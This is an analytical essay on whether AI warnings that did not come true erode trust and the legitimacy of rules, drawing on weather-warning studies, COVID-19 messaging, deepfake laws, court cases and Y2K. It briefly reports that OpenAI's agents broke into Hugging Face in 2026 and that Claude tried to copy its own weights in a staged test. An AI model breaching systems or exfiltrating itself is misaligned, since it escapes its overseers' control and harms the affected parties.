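Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, the classic cry-wolf pattern, but people did not always act on that trust. LeClerc measured compliance against a control group that received no advice, so a score of 1 means the advice made no difference. At the 40% threshold, the score was about 1, even though false alarms were rare and overall trust was highest. The advice at this threshold missed 11 of 18 dangerous nights, and LeClerc suggests that missed freezes may have harmed performance.

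Raising the threshold from the correct 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality among people who received only advice. At the 20% threshold, also showing people the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, where the best possible result was $920. Trust also rose, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

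These false-alarm rates range only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment cannot show what happens when false alarms are rare. The participants were students who could win a few dollars, and no real roads were at risk. Unlike in the field studies, LeClerc assigned the false-alarm rates, so differences between places cannot explain the results.

In his earlier experiments, though, participants who first saw poor forecasts did not regain trust after the forecasts improved. Probabilities also did not help with every decision. When the chance of freezing was roughly 17% to 23%, salting was worthwhile, but people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. Many of the AI risks in dispute are far less likely than that. The experts' estimate of a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths may be well founded and still make listeners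 less inclined to act.

### Revised projections and expired forecasts

Warnings about COVID-19 were both scientific and politically divisive. In May and June 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults to test different ways of presenting models of the virus's spread. The university's summary, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that alarming accounts of what would happen if people ignored the projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people with less scientific knowledge.

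Sensational messages worked, at least at first. Dolan's (2020) summary, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, takes the erosion in its title from a different result. It reports that reversals in the projections were associated with lower public trust in science. Kreps and Kriner infer that alarming messages gain support in the short term but may reduce trust later, when new data contradict them. That is plausible, but they measured the gain and the loss separately over two months. They did not follow people who had believed an alarming projection and then saw it turn out to be wrong.

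The critic's identity also mattered. Support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13% among people who read a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models. Their support for science in general also fell. Criticism from Republicans had little effect overall and increased support among Democrats. Kriner's explanation is that people expected Republicans to attack the models, so they learned nothing new from the attack, whereas criticism from a Democrat surprised them.

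Party loyalty shaped this result, and the parties have not divided over AI in the same way, but the idea probably still applies. A long-standing sceptic who says an AI warning has failed is unlikely to change many minds. The same statement may do more damage if it comes from someone who used to give such warnings, or from a researcher who takes the risk seriously, such as Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial of novices.

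In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed a set of forecasts of climate catastrophe. They point out that people observe such forecasts only when they fail, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of the end of the world. The public therefore sees only failures, whether the risk was real or imaginary.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller online presence, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. Readers are therefore more likely to see forecasts without caveats. This finding is a correlation, and the confident forecasts may have spread because famous people made them. But people who repeated Amodei's 2023 testimony also left out its condition about safeguards.

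Caveats do not reliably protect a speaker's credibility either. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested whether people trust scientific evidence less when its source admits uncertainty. They expected the loss of trust to be larger among people whose beliefs the evidence supported. If they were right and the same holds for AI, a hedged warning would lose some trust among people who are already worried.

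### Alarm about disinformation

A warning can also have effects long before anyone tests it. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) examines warnings about false information online, which are similar to warnings about election deepfakes. The experiment took place in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, with 1,790 Americans. One group read an article that described disinformation in alarming terms. A second read a balanced article that cited the same studies, plus others showing that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects. A control group read nothing. All three groups then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

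| Outcome, compared with the control group | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation is a serious problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with how US democracy works | −0.19 | no clear effect |
| Support for restrictive rules on online speech | +0.19 | no clear effect |
| Acceptance of election results | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Support for democracy as a system | no clear effect | no clear effect |

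The alarming article had small effects, changing satisfaction and support for restrictions by about a tenth of a standard deviation each. Both changes only just reached statistical significance, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ask for more research on whether the effect on satisfaction is robust. They also point out that people had read only one short article, and that the control group already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for more alarm. They expect the effects to build up as people see many such warnings over the years, but a one-day survey cannot test that.

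Readers of the balanced article learned that the danger was smaller than they had heard, much as people could from the counts of deepfakes after the 2024 elections. They rated the problem about half a standard deviation lower than the control group did, but supported restrictions just as much. The experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether support for a rule falls when people learn that the harm behind it is smaller than they thought.

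This may be because support for a rule takes longer to change than an opinion about a problem, or because people wanted rules on online speech for reasons other than the spread of false information, such as a general dislike of the companies. Either way, the result fits the distinction between credibility and legitimacy, because an audience can find a warning much less convincing and still accept the rule.

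### From weather to AI

AI warnings come from company executives, academics, campaigners and politicians and may take years to test, whereas a tornado warning comes from one agency and is right or wrong within hours. LeClerc's participants learned the outcome of 60 forecasts in one sitting. Someone who has followed AI since 2023 has seen perhaps two or three warnings tested, and experts still disagree about the results. With so few outcomes, most people cannot learn from experience how reliable the speakers are, so they depend on others to tell them whether a warning failed. This makes the COVID-19 experiments a better guide than the weather studies.

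The weather research also provides little evidence about spillover. Ripberger and colleagues studied how one agency's record on tornadoes affects trust in that same agency. To measure spillover, researchers would have to test whether false tornado warnings make people ignore flood warnings, or warnings from a different agency. Many people warn about AI, so a listener might blame only the person who was wrong, or might decide that everyone worried about AI exaggerates. Jones took the second view in an essay that linked AI forecasts to Elon Musk's prediction of a man on Mars, but one essay can't show how common that view is.

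AI warnings also differ from evacuation orders in what people have to do in response. Residents who obey an evacuation order must leave home and pay for somewhere to stay, even if the alarm is false. Most people who hear a warning about AI only hold an opinion afterwards, and they lose nothing by keeping it. This may be one reason why 61% of Americans in the UC San Diego survey were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the 2026 election, two years after a warning about deepfakes had largely not come true. The survey gives no comparable figure for 2024, and people had seen far more AI ads by 2026, so it is not evidence of a trend. Legislators and companies are more like the evacuees, because they spend time, money and political support on acting and remember when it seemed unnecessary.

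Warning systems can lose influence by missing dangers as well as by raising false alarms, and this lesson probably does carry over to AI. On average, LeClerc's participants trusted the advice with the fewest false alarms slightly more than the other advice, though their trust was still low. Their decisions matched that advice no more often than the decisions of people who had not received it. AI experts who say little for fear of raising false alarms also risk losing influence. Few people had publicly warned that hundreds of a developer's own agents would cooperate to break into another company, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. If experts had issued warnings only once they had proof, they would have had little to say until after the attack.

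The closest thing to a direct measurement of how people revise their belief in an AI warning comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of superforecasters and specialists, who had agreed to think about the numbers. Most of them did not lower their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak after researchers told them directly the result of the 2026 laboratory trial.

Members of the public would probably react differently, and perhaps more strongly, to a headline saying that AI does not help people make biological weapons. Researchers could test this by surveying the same few thousand people every six months about specific warnings and speakers. They would need to begin before the result was known, and the months before the window for Amodei's botnet warning opens in March 2027 would be a good time.

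## How unfulfilled warnings are used in politics and in court

People who oppose an AI rule have more reason than most to remember which warnings about AI failed, because a failed warning makes the rule look like a mistake. Since 2023 they have often accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf. Few of the warnings they cite were predictions that could have failed by now, and the accusation does not appear to have decided any of the main American disputes over AI rules. The governor, the president and the judges who rejected rules mostly gave other reasons.

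### The accusation

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, moderated a panel on AI at the newspaper's DealBook Summit. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", and that people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The investor Sarah Guo told the panel that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world".

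Guo's history is doubtful. Some Victorian doctors feared that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear than the one Guo describes. Roose described how audiences reacted and did not name a failed forecast. In *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* (Techdirt, 2024), a review of the year, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the harsher charge that "doomers" frighten people to win support for strict rules, and that the officials who listen to them come to regret it.

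Critics often cite OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was a precaution, and OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe, but the delay looks silly in retrospect because anyone can now download far more capable models. A fairer criticism is that the publicity led people to associate the word "dangerous" with a model that turned out to be fairly harmless.

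The pause letter of March 2023, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers went on to train more powerful systems without pausing, and no catastrophe followed. This does not refute the letter, because its signatories had not claimed that disaster would follow without a pause. Critics can reasonably reply that by asking for an immediate halt, the letter implied that the danger was fairly near. But the signatories' main complaint was that developers were building systems faster than they could learn to control them. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence that the signatories were right.

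The extinction statement of May 2023 is even harder to count as a false alarm. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Like the letter, it sets no date, and it does not even propose a rule.

Some individuals were less careful. Techdirt quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that there would be no humans on the planet "in the not-too-distant future". It also quotes Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, who was "not even sure we'll get out of this decade". Leahy's remark at least has a rough time limit, and nobody can call it false before 2030. These quotations are good evidence that some advocates spoke in alarming terms, but not that a prediction failed.

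### A search for failed predictions

Around the start of 2025, a writer who shares the advocates' worries looked for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. The writer checked a sample of public accusations of failed predictions, including Roose's and an opinion piece in Forbes, and found that none cited one. Some accusers treated a call for regulation as a forecast. Others criticized forecasts whose dates had not yet passed, such as the 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI smarter than people could take until 2043 to arrive. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter, and nobody supplied one that qualified.

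This is weak evidence that no such prediction exists. The writer called the method imperfect because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers were on the advocates' side. The search also covered only catastrophes, so its result does not apply to people who expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. Cautious or evasive speakers also avoid making specific predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could rapidly improve itself and overpower humanity, refuses to say when. The writer conceded that people are entitled to distrust predictions of a disaster that can always be postponed.

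Exaggeration by supporters may damage credibility more than failed predictions do. One popular social media account told its followers that Anthropic had caught its model Claude trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), and that they might all be dead soon. The account did not mention that researchers had set up the situation to see what Claude would do.

The search did find proposed rules that now look far too strict. Many of them used a *compute threshold*, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training above which a rule applies. Developers know in advance how many operations they will use, and that number roughly indicates how capable the model will be. The table lists several proposals that Techdirt collected and one from the search, by the nonprofit The Future Society.

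| Who proposed it | Threshold | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23 operations | ban on open models |
| The Future Society | 10^23 to 10^26 | outside audits and security rules; pause or withdraw models not proven trustworthy |
| Connor Leahy | 10^24 | cap on computing power |
| Future of Life Institute | 10^25 | strict regulation of "fewer than 10" existing systems |
| International Center for Future Generations | 10^25 | ban on releasing open models |
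| Campaign for AI Safety | the level of GPT-3 | ban on developing anything above it |

Meta trained its open model Llama 2 with more than 10^23 operations and released it in July 2023. A ban at that level would have covered it, and one campaigner called on the government to stop the release. Llama 2 has been available since then without causing a catastrophe.

Techdirt misreads the proposals when it says that all the proposed prohibitions "claimed that past thresholds would bring DOOM". Some of the listed proposals were not bans, and a rule can be worth having even if disaster is unlikely. But the critics have a good point about the downsides of banning models. A ban on Llama 2 would have denied the model to every researcher and company that used it, and in hindsight it would have prevented very little. The ban's supporters did not make a false prediction, but they overestimated the danger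 compared with what the ban would have taken away, and that mistake should also make people more sceptical of their next proposal.

The venture capitalist Krishnan Rohit complained that the threshold was "always just a bit higher than where we are today". Someone who believes that danger begins beyond the best tested model would keep raising the threshold as developers test better ones. But people who see it rise several times without incident will learn to ignore it.

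### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, was the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI in the United States in response to warnings of catastrophe. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and have a way to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

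Supporters argued that companies were building systems that could help people carry out mass attacks, and that voluntary promises were unenforceable. Opponents, including start-ups and academic researchers, argued that liability would discourage research and make it risky to release open models. Techdirt presents Governor Newsom's veto in September 2024 as part of the backlash against "AI panic", because he asked for regulation based on evidence.

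Newsom's message does not support that reading very well. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did ask for "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but this means studying how their abilities are developing, not waiting for injuries. He did not mention any warning that had not come true.

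Supporters of the bill did not accept that a lack of evidence was the problem. In a California Senate press release, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and complained that Newsom had faulted it in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom called for mandatory safety protocols, which were the bill's main requirement.

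They are right that the objections are in tension, which suggests that other considerations mattered too. Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and much of the industry opposed the bill. Nobody outside his office knows how much either fact influenced him.

The successor law supports the view that the burden on companies mattered more than the evidence. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, still selects models by the computing power used to train them, a kind of test he criticised in his veto. But it drops most of what companies had feared, including liability for catastrophic harm and the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and mainly requires companies to publish information and report incidents. Jankowski, in *Newsom vetoed SB1047*, a post on a personal website, also argues that the drafters answered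 the governor's concerns about scope and liability.

Evidence of danger had grown somewhat by the time Newsom signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted extra protections against biological misuse in the preceding months. This may have made it easier for him to accept a law on catastrophic risk, but the law's lighter duties are a simpler explanation.

### Biden's order and Europe's AI Act

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Republican Party had promised this in its July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that described existing AI policies as barriers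 to American innovation and called for AI free of ideological bias.

These reasons do not depend on whether any warning about AI came true. Republicans made the promise before the November 2024 elections, so the lack of damage from deepfakes that autumn cannot have prompted it.

In December 2024, according to Techdirt, a bipartisan U.S. House task force found limited evidence for restricting open models and advised Congress not to burden developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". The task force was asking for proof before regulation, which is different from saying that earlier warnings had proved false. Its finding on open models agreed with what academic researchers had said that year about the lack of evidence of marginal risk.

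Techdirt also presents the European Union's AI Act as a cautionary tale. Its lead drafter, Gabriele Mazzini, later said that the regulatory bar might be too high. He was concerned that companies might not know what the law required, a problem that better evidence of harm would not have solved.

### The spread of deepfake laws

Laws against election deepfakes spread after 2024 even though the warnings behind them had not come true, which suggests that an unfulfilled warning is not enough to discredit a rule. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight of those states require a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even if they carry a label.

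Sixteen states passed laws on political deepfakes in 2024, and a handful already had them, so roughly ten must have adopted their first one after that year's quiet elections. Massachusetts was a holdout. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reported in August that the state Senate had still not acted on bills from the House.

Legislators had reasons to continue even if no deepfake had changed an election. The midterm campaigns gave them many new fakes to cite, and labels are easy to require. Legislators are also candidates, so they can readily imagine being the target of a fake.

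Laws against sexually explicit deepfakes spread even further. By August 2026 every state except Ohio and New Mexico had one, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Victims could describe what had happened to them, so legislators didn't need a forecast of harm. This evidence probably helps explain why 48 states have these laws and only 31 have laws on election deepfakes. Free-speech protection for political satire probably explains some of the difference too, because it makes the election laws harder to defend.

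Campaigns do not seem to have taken the election laws very seriously. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project compared AI ads from states with and without disclosure laws for Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 29% of the ads from states with a law carried a disclaimer, compared with 32% of those from states without a law. He cautioned that some of these laws cover only certain uses of AI and that others may have come into force after an ad aired. Still, if the laws had strongly affected campaigns, disclaimers should have been much more common in the states that had them. In August, New York Democrats filed a complaint alleging that Bruce Blakeman had broken the state's disclosure law by using AI in his ads.

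### Why a court can demand evidence of harm

A legislature can usually regulate a product based on a reasonable worry about it. In the United States, such a worry is usually not enough to restrict speech, because the First Amendment protects most speech, including many deliberate lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. States can punish a few kinds of falsehood, such as defamation and fraud, but the victim typically has to show an actual injury.

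A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass a test called *strict scrutiny* unless one of those exceptions applies. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, such as fair elections, and that no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not show that the games caused harm. A court can therefore strike down a speech law because the warning behind it lacks evidence, even if the same warning would be enough to support a car safety rule.

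### *Kohls v. Bonta*

The leading case on election deepfakes began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it, and Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills against deceptive election content. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

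One of the laws, AB 2839, barred people from distributing realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It allowed parody only with a prominent label. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, a month before the election, so the absence of damage in November cannot have influenced that decision. He struck the law down permanently in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California).

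In August 2025 the judge concluded that political deepfakes "pose a risk to election integrity" and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire and accepted the testimony of California's expert that deepfakes can change voters' behaviour and reduce their trust in elections. Researchers who had counted the fakes of 2024 were more sceptical about the danger.

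AB 2839 failed because it made a fake illegal if it was "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whether or not it did. The judge called this "speculative and prophylactic rather than remedial or concrete". Defamation law, by contrast, lets the injured person sue over an actual injury. AB 2839 also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. The judge suggested that California could instead target false speech that actually interferes with voting, target lies about when and where to vote, or limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm.

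Evidence did matter to one part of the ruling. California had enough evidence that the problem existed but too little that it needed this remedy. Its expert said that fakes spread too fast and stay in people's minds too long for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checking was already working on a large scale. The burden of proof was on the state, and the judge found no substantial evidence that milder measures such as fact-checking would fail. He also thought the required label would "kill the joke".

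The other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. California defended it by arguing that such deepfakes cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The judge did not need to decide whether this was true, because he ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). Even proof that deepfakes had changed an election would not have saved the law. California then agreed not to enforce it against online platforms, so the judge left the free-speech question open.

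California appealed in September 2025, and the ruling on AB 2655 was still before a federal appeals court in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). The ruling did not cover a third, narrower California law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to label AI-made ads. AB 2355 does not apply to individuals, so in 2026 supporters of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, could freely post AI videos of him as a Jedi and as Batman. The article presents Arizona's disclosure law as a better model. That law applies only in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire, and starts with a penalty of $10 a day.

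### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026. Its law banned distributing deceptive election ads in reckless disregard of the "risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the ad carried a large disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park objected that the law required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk, not actual harm. This left speakers to guess how risky their own posts were, and officials to decide whom to punish. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

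The plaintiffs' expert in the Hawaii case also made an argument about marginal risk, pointing out that written misinformation can be convincing, memorable and quick to spread too, so these features are not unique to deepfakes. Judge Park did not rule on that argument and relied instead on the state's failure to show that it needed a ban. Both sides' experts agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes would help, though Hawaii's expert objected, mainly because it would cost more. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an excessively broad law.

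By contrast, a federal appeals court left Minnesota's ban in force in February 2026 while a lawsuit continued, because the state legislator who had sued waited 16 months after the law passed to request a suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The decision rested on that delay rather than on any question of harm, so it gives little indication of whether the ban is constitutional.

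Most AI safety rules do not restrict speech, so these rulings do not directly threaten them. A rule that companies must secure their models against theft, for example, would normally need only a rational justification. It is less clear how courts would treat rules that require companies to publish information. Judge Mendez cited a 2024 appeals court decision that applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A developer could try the same argument against SB 53, which relies heavily on making developers publish safety information. California would then need good evidence that the risks were real, though a court might treat technical safety documents more leniently than political speech.

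### Did the rules lose legitimacy?

For the most part, AI rules did not lose legitimacy because of unfulfilled warnings. Deepfake laws lost in court, but judges accepted the states' aim and objected to the means. Voters still wanted such laws two years after the quiet elections of 2024, judging by polling that Wesleyan researchers cited in Salon. Federal rules on advanced AI did lose political support, but the people who repealed them had economic and partisan objections that they would have held even if the warnings had come true.

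Even some critics of the deepfake laws accept the warning. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, published on the day of the midterms, Gardner and Cleland (2026) called the concerns legitimate. They cited a report by the registrar of Los Angeles County that someone had used AI to alter footage of ballot counting in the June primary to support claims of fraud. They expected some of the state laws to work and others to fail. They objected to defining the technology and then banning it, because a narrow definition of AI would let a liar switch to another tool and a broad one could cover ordinary photo editing. In their view, legislators should punish the deception, whatever tool produces it.

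The reasons officials give in public don't always show why they acted. A legislator who privately thinks that advocates exaggerate may never introduce a bill, and nobody will record the reason. Failed warnings may therefore have kept some AI safety bills from being written. The House task force's demand for "demonstrable risk" may also partly reflect fatigue with earlier alarms. But in the cases where officials had to explain themselves, they gave much more weight to a rule's cost, its wording and its conflict with existing law than to whether the harm had appeared.

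## What an unfulfilled warning says about later ones

Officials who rejected AI rules rarely cited failed warnings as a reason, but anyone who heard a warning that did not come true still has to decide how much to believe the next one. The harm may have failed to appear for any of five reasons, and only some of them justify trusting the speaker less.

### Five reasons a harm may not appear

When a predicted harm does not appear, the warning may have been *wrong*, because the danger did not exist or was much smaller than the speaker thought. It may have been *early*, as a warning about AI-run cyberattacks would have seemed in 2024 but not in 2026. People may have *prevented* the harm, perhaps because they heard the warning. The harm may have gone *unobserved*, as could happen with a fake voice message that circulates only in private chat groups. Or the harm may always have been *unlikely*.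 If a speaker correctly gives a harm a 5% chance, it will fail to appear 19 times out of 20.

A speaker whose warning has failed will prefer some of these reasons to others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued the defences that experts use when events prove them wrong. CXO Advisory's chapter summary of his book lists three of them: the timing was off, it was a close call, or it was bad luck. Such defences are sometimes true, so a listener cannot dismiss them outright. But each reason, if true, should leave different evidence.

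| Why the harm did not appear | Evidence that would support this reason | Effect on trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was wrong | People who took no precautions were fine too, or a direct test showed that the mechanism does not work | Falls, and falls further if the speaker was confident |
| The warning was early | The steps that lead to the harm are becoming easier or more common | Falls for the speaker's dates, less for the rest |
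| Someone prevented the harm | People who took no precautions suffered, or the harm appeared in tests without the safeguard | Little or no fall |
| Nobody observed the harm | A careful search afterwards finds cases | May rise |
| The harm was always unlikely | Across many subjects, the speaker's warnings come true about as often as stated | Falls very slightly |

Several of these reasons can apply to one warning, because most warnings have several parts.

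### Y2K and the prevention paradox

The preparedness paradox, in which a warning that prevents harm looks mistaken, is also called the *prevention paradox*, a name public health researchers use for a different idea. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* credits the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose with observing that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each participant, so public support for it may be weak.

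The Y2K bug is the most familiar example of an averted harm. Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, and many computer systems still did so in the 1990s. After 31 December 1999, such a system could read 00 as 1900 and get an age, a debt or an expiry date wrong. Experts feared that power companies would shut down and airlines would stop flying. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion. The date changed with few major disruptions, and people came to remember the effort as an overreaction.

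The officials responsible disagreed. The director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to set up, said that without the work the bug would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many countries. The best support for this comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward before repairing it. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes one at a Chrysler car plant in 1997, where the security system shut down and would let nobody in or out. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear company ran the same test on a reactor's computers, which could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas ran Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had an interest in showing that the work was worthwhile, but the tests are hard to dismiss because they show how unrepaired systems behaved when their clocks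 reached the new date.

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He pointed out that small firms and schools that had not checked their systems reopened in January 2000 with few problems, if any. Many organisations had also started their 2000 financial year during 1999, and no critical system failed. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical failures had appeared, the same ratio implied none in 2000, so Quiggin argued that by the middle of 1999 officials had enough evidence to choose a cheaper policy of repairing most systems only when they broke. He had said much the same in newspaper articles before the date, so he was evaluating his own forecast.

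Italy was the most disputed comparison. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British group advised travellers to avoid the country around the New Year, but nothing serious happened there. However, Italy had made preparations. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported that the widely quoted £1.6 million in Italian government spending covered only the running costs of coordination. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $97 per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computer systems, compared with $195 in the United States. Late starters could also buy better tools. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and eventually only a few pennies.

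Italy is therefore evidence that a later and cheaper effort was enough, not that no effort was needed. Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia did not copy the Italians. Part of the answer is that the countries that started early had paid for the tools.

The Y2K warning was wrong about the chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the end of 1999, testing suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The first projection was at least 2,000 times too high. The most apocalyptic forecasts had depended on these chips, because nobody could have replaced them all in time.

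Some harm also went unreported or unnoticed. The committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many there. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas writes that nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

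It is harder to say how much of the money was well spent, because nobody has done the evaluation that could settle the question. The research company IDC put the worldwide cost of overstating the problem at $70 billion, Chris Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That was about a fifth of the $320 billion IDC estimated had been spent in total. Quiggin's estimate of the waste is much higher. Leon Kappelman, an American professor who had sat on several Y2K technical committees, guessed that 80% to 90% of the spending was on target. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had compared rich countries with places such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers. The clock tests are good evidence that repairs prevented real failures, but Thomas, who had reason to defend the whole programme, concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat.

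People can look for the same evidence about AI. Testing a model without its filters, as researchers did in the laboratory trial of novices, is like setting a computer's clock forward to test for Y2K faults. Campaigns that dropped their restraint in the 2026 midterms resemble the firms that did not prepare for Y2K. But Y2K was an easier case because engineers could find the fault by reading the code, and everybody knew the date.

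### How far trust should fall

A listener who cannot tell which of the five reasons applies can still estimate how much less to trust the speaker. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is reliable, meaning that harms the speaker says have a 5% chance of happening do happen 5% of the time. Otherwise the speaker is an alarmist, and the harms have a 0.1% chance of happening whatever number the speaker gives.

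The speaker warns of a 5% chance of harm, and nothing happens. A reliable speaker would see this outcome 95% of the time and an alarmist 99.9% of the time. *Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It multiplies each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened, and then compares the results:

trust afterwards = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.49

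The listener's trust falls only from 50% to 49%, because both kinds of speaker expected the harm not to appear. The other rows below use the same formula.

| What happens | Trust in the speaker afterwards |
|---|---|
| One 5% warning does not come true | 49% |
| Ten independent 5% warnings do not come true | 38% |
| One 80% warning does not come true | 17% |
| One 80% warning does not come true, after precautions that would have cut the chance to 10% | 47% |
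| One 5% warning comes true | 98% |

One confident warning that fails to come true reduces trust in a speaker far more than ten cautious ones. The fourth row shows the prevention paradox. If a reliable speaker's warning would have led people to take precautions, we would expect no harm whether or not the speaker is reliable, so trust should barely change. But the listener must have some reason to think that the precautions work, or every speaker whose warning failed could say that precautions prevented the harm.

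Ten warnings about the same event are not independent and should count as one, because they all prove right or wrong together. If a campaigner warns in ten speeches of a 5% risk to a single election and the harm does not occur, the campaigner has lost one point of trust rather than twelve.

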